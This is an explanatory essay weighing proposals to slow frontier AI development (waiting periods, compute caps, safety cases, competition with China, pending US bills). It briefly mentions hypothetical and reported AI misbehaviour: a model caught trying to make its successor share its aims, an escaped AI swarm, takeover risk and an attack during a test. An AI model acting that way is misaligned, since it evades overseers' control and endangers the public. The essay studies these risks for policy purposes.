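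A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects build up. How much it slows research depends on how fast models are improving. If each month's new model makes research 5% faster, a company that has to use two-month-old models works about 9% more slowly than it could (1 ÷ 1.05² ≈ 0.91). If the monthly gain is 50%, the company works about 56% more slowly (1 ÷ 1.5² ≈ 0.44). The wait therefore slows research only a little at first, and much more once AI is rapidly improving itself.

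A cap on the share of computing power spent on capabilities slows development from the first day because it leaves fewer chips for every capabilities experiment. In Dean and Larsen's example, lowering the share from 66% to 15% would remove more than three-quarters of that computing power.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Lifland's figures are lower still, because a company keeps working while it waits.

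Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately. They found that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They give the same explanation, that research continues with an AI model only slightly behind the newest. Their results roughly match Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, since both rely on the same forecasting model.

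All these figures are very uncertain. Lifland gives medians of wide ranges, and he thinks the estimate for the delayed training run is slightly too low. For the 60–90-day wait, he generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, and Congress is very unlikely to pass it by January. If his other assumptions are right, the real delay would be shorter than he estimates.

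The differences between the measures matter more than the exact number of days, and they have a plausible explanation. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true for Anthropic, but a measure can put one company at a large disadvantage and still give everyone else very little time. The modelling also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to make the next model safer and harder to steal.

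### Computing caps or safety cases

Lifland and his colleagues want to cap research computing. Amodei would prefer to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also prefers to block internal deployment, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

The argument for safety cases is that they respond to danger, while a cap applies whether or not anything is wrong. If staff caught a model trying to make its successor share its own aims, a cap would let the company keep using the model with fewer chips, while a safety-case rule would require the company to stop using it until it had a remedy. Safety cases also reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient methods, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable. Most of the time gained from a fixed cap comes early,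 when AI is relatively less capable, but extra time is most valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can do more of the safety research.

In the summer, the AI Futures Project called a well-run risk ceiling the ideal system, but a later post on its blog argues that it should not come first. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval."

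Westover also thinks such a rule would act too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. The rule would not address the danger that spies steal a company's methods before it has deployed anything. And a regulator could treat some companies more leniently than others, whereas a cap would set the same percentage for all.

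Westover has the better argument for now. Outside auditors would be more independent than OpenAI was when it judged its own safeguards for Astra, but they would have no better science. A cap doesn't depend on that science. But a cap would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during a test and needed only a small part of OpenAI's computing power. A cap would therefore work best alongside a power to suspend a model when there is evidence that it is unsafe, which is much easier to find than proof that it is safe.

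In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. Ideally they would use both, because caps slow research immediately and waiting periods do more in the long run. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

### What the extra time is for

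Extra time improves safety only if people use it well. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study real faults in today's models. He would use the time to improve alignment and safeguards, let outside evaluators confirm the results, and let the public debate how society should use AI.

Lifland doubts this would be enough. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that getting the risk that low probably also requires an agreement with China.

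Amodei and Lifland have partly different goals. An extra year could greatly reduce a risk and still leave it far too high for Lifland. But Amodei also says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland disagrees.

Amodei's specific proposals fall short even of his own target of a year or two. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would gain about four months. An agency could lengthen the wait, and his outline includes other measures, but he has not shown that together they would gain a year. Of the measures with published estimates, only the computing cap comes close to a year.

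Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover either. They would use the year to set up a longer-lasting arrangement. Westover would also have companies protect their models against foreign governments, work on alignment in ways that add little to capabilities, and develop the science of risk assessment. Better security may be the most achievable of these in a year, since engineers already know much of what it requires.

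Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable. He also wanted companies to use the time for serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing. The waiting period annawang suggests would have an advantage here over a delayed training run, because companies could use the new model only for safety testing, while a delay comes with no such condition. However, one reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

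### Whether China would overtake the United States

If American companies alone slow down, Chinese companies may catch up. Amodei estimates that Chinese companies are rarely more than six to 12 months behind the American frontier, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they are four to eight months behind.

The group nevertheless estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and use methods that Americans discovered, so an American pause would slow them too. Racing may not protect the American lead, because if American companies can't keep spies out, China could obtain their best models soon after the companies build them.

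In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) of Forethought argues that America's more durable advantage is in chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. The United States could therefore let its lead shrink while it improved security, then use a fraction of its own chips to match China's pace. Parrack adds that working steadily might be no slower overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

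This makes a slowdown of several months look feasible. A slowdown of several years looks riskier, because export controls could fail in that time or China could pool its chips in a single project. Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China's progress. They would extend the lead over China, but the size of that lead would still limit how long a slowdown could last. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years, and perhaps decades, of additional time.

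### Other objections to slowing down

Some people worry that a slowdown would only delay progress. Companies would keep buying chips, and if the rules collapsed, they could use them all for research at once. The AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder" and takes the danger seriously, especially for a long international agreement. Its plan for such an agreement includes a threat to destroy computing power if the agreement breaks down. Using the chips to serve customers doesn't remove the problem, since a company could switch them back to research.

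Better methods can accumulate in the same way if a rule delays only training runs. Lifland therefore wants to slow the research itself, so that less unused progress has built up when training resumes. This risk is a good reason to prefer a cap to a training ban, and to raise the cap gradually instead of lifting it all at once.

Slowing AI may also delay medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does bring such cures, a year's delay would mean that many people die who could have lived. Amodei supports pacing anyway because he thinks building AI too fast is reckless. Existing models would also remain available under pacing. Under the cap in Dean and Larsen's example, customers, who could include medical researchers, would get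 more than twice as much computing power as before. But more access to current models won't be enough if a cure requires a more capable one.

Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. He thinks outside monitoring works in banking only because the government requires it, and that a well-paid industry would soon capture evaluators who depend on its goodwill. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary pacing, but a weaker one against a law that also binds Anthropic, which Amodei now wants. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also says that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules and that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits.

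Even a fair law could favour the leading companies. If every company slowed by the same proportion, their ranking would stay much the same. If each could use no more than 15% of its computing power for research, a company with a million chips would still have ten times the research capacity of one with 100,000. A regulator could limit this advantage by setting lower percentages for the largest companies.

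Critics also ask why a company that believes in the danger doesn't stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Short of that, he could point to Gan's earlier model, in which other companies slow down only partly when one does. But acting alone can still achieve something. Westover thinks that a company shows it is serious by making a costly cut now, which helps others coordinate, whereas a promise to stop later is hard to believe. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. A 14-day wait is a weak signal of seriousness, but it gives Anthropic practice with a waiting period that a regulator could later lengthen.

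### Talks with China and proposed American bans

The United States and China have discussed AI safety but have not agreed to slow AI development. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the reporting channel. It could help one country warn the other about an escaped swarm, but it does not limit either country's research.

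Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this. A pacing agreement would need far more, including a way for each country to check how the other is using its chips.

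Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Such a ban would have to define how much AI help counts as self-improvement, since every leading developer already uses AI in its research.

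AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI's dangers and could push one through, though the White House might not welcome it. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so even a narrow limit on the pace of development would probably need his support or many Republican votes.
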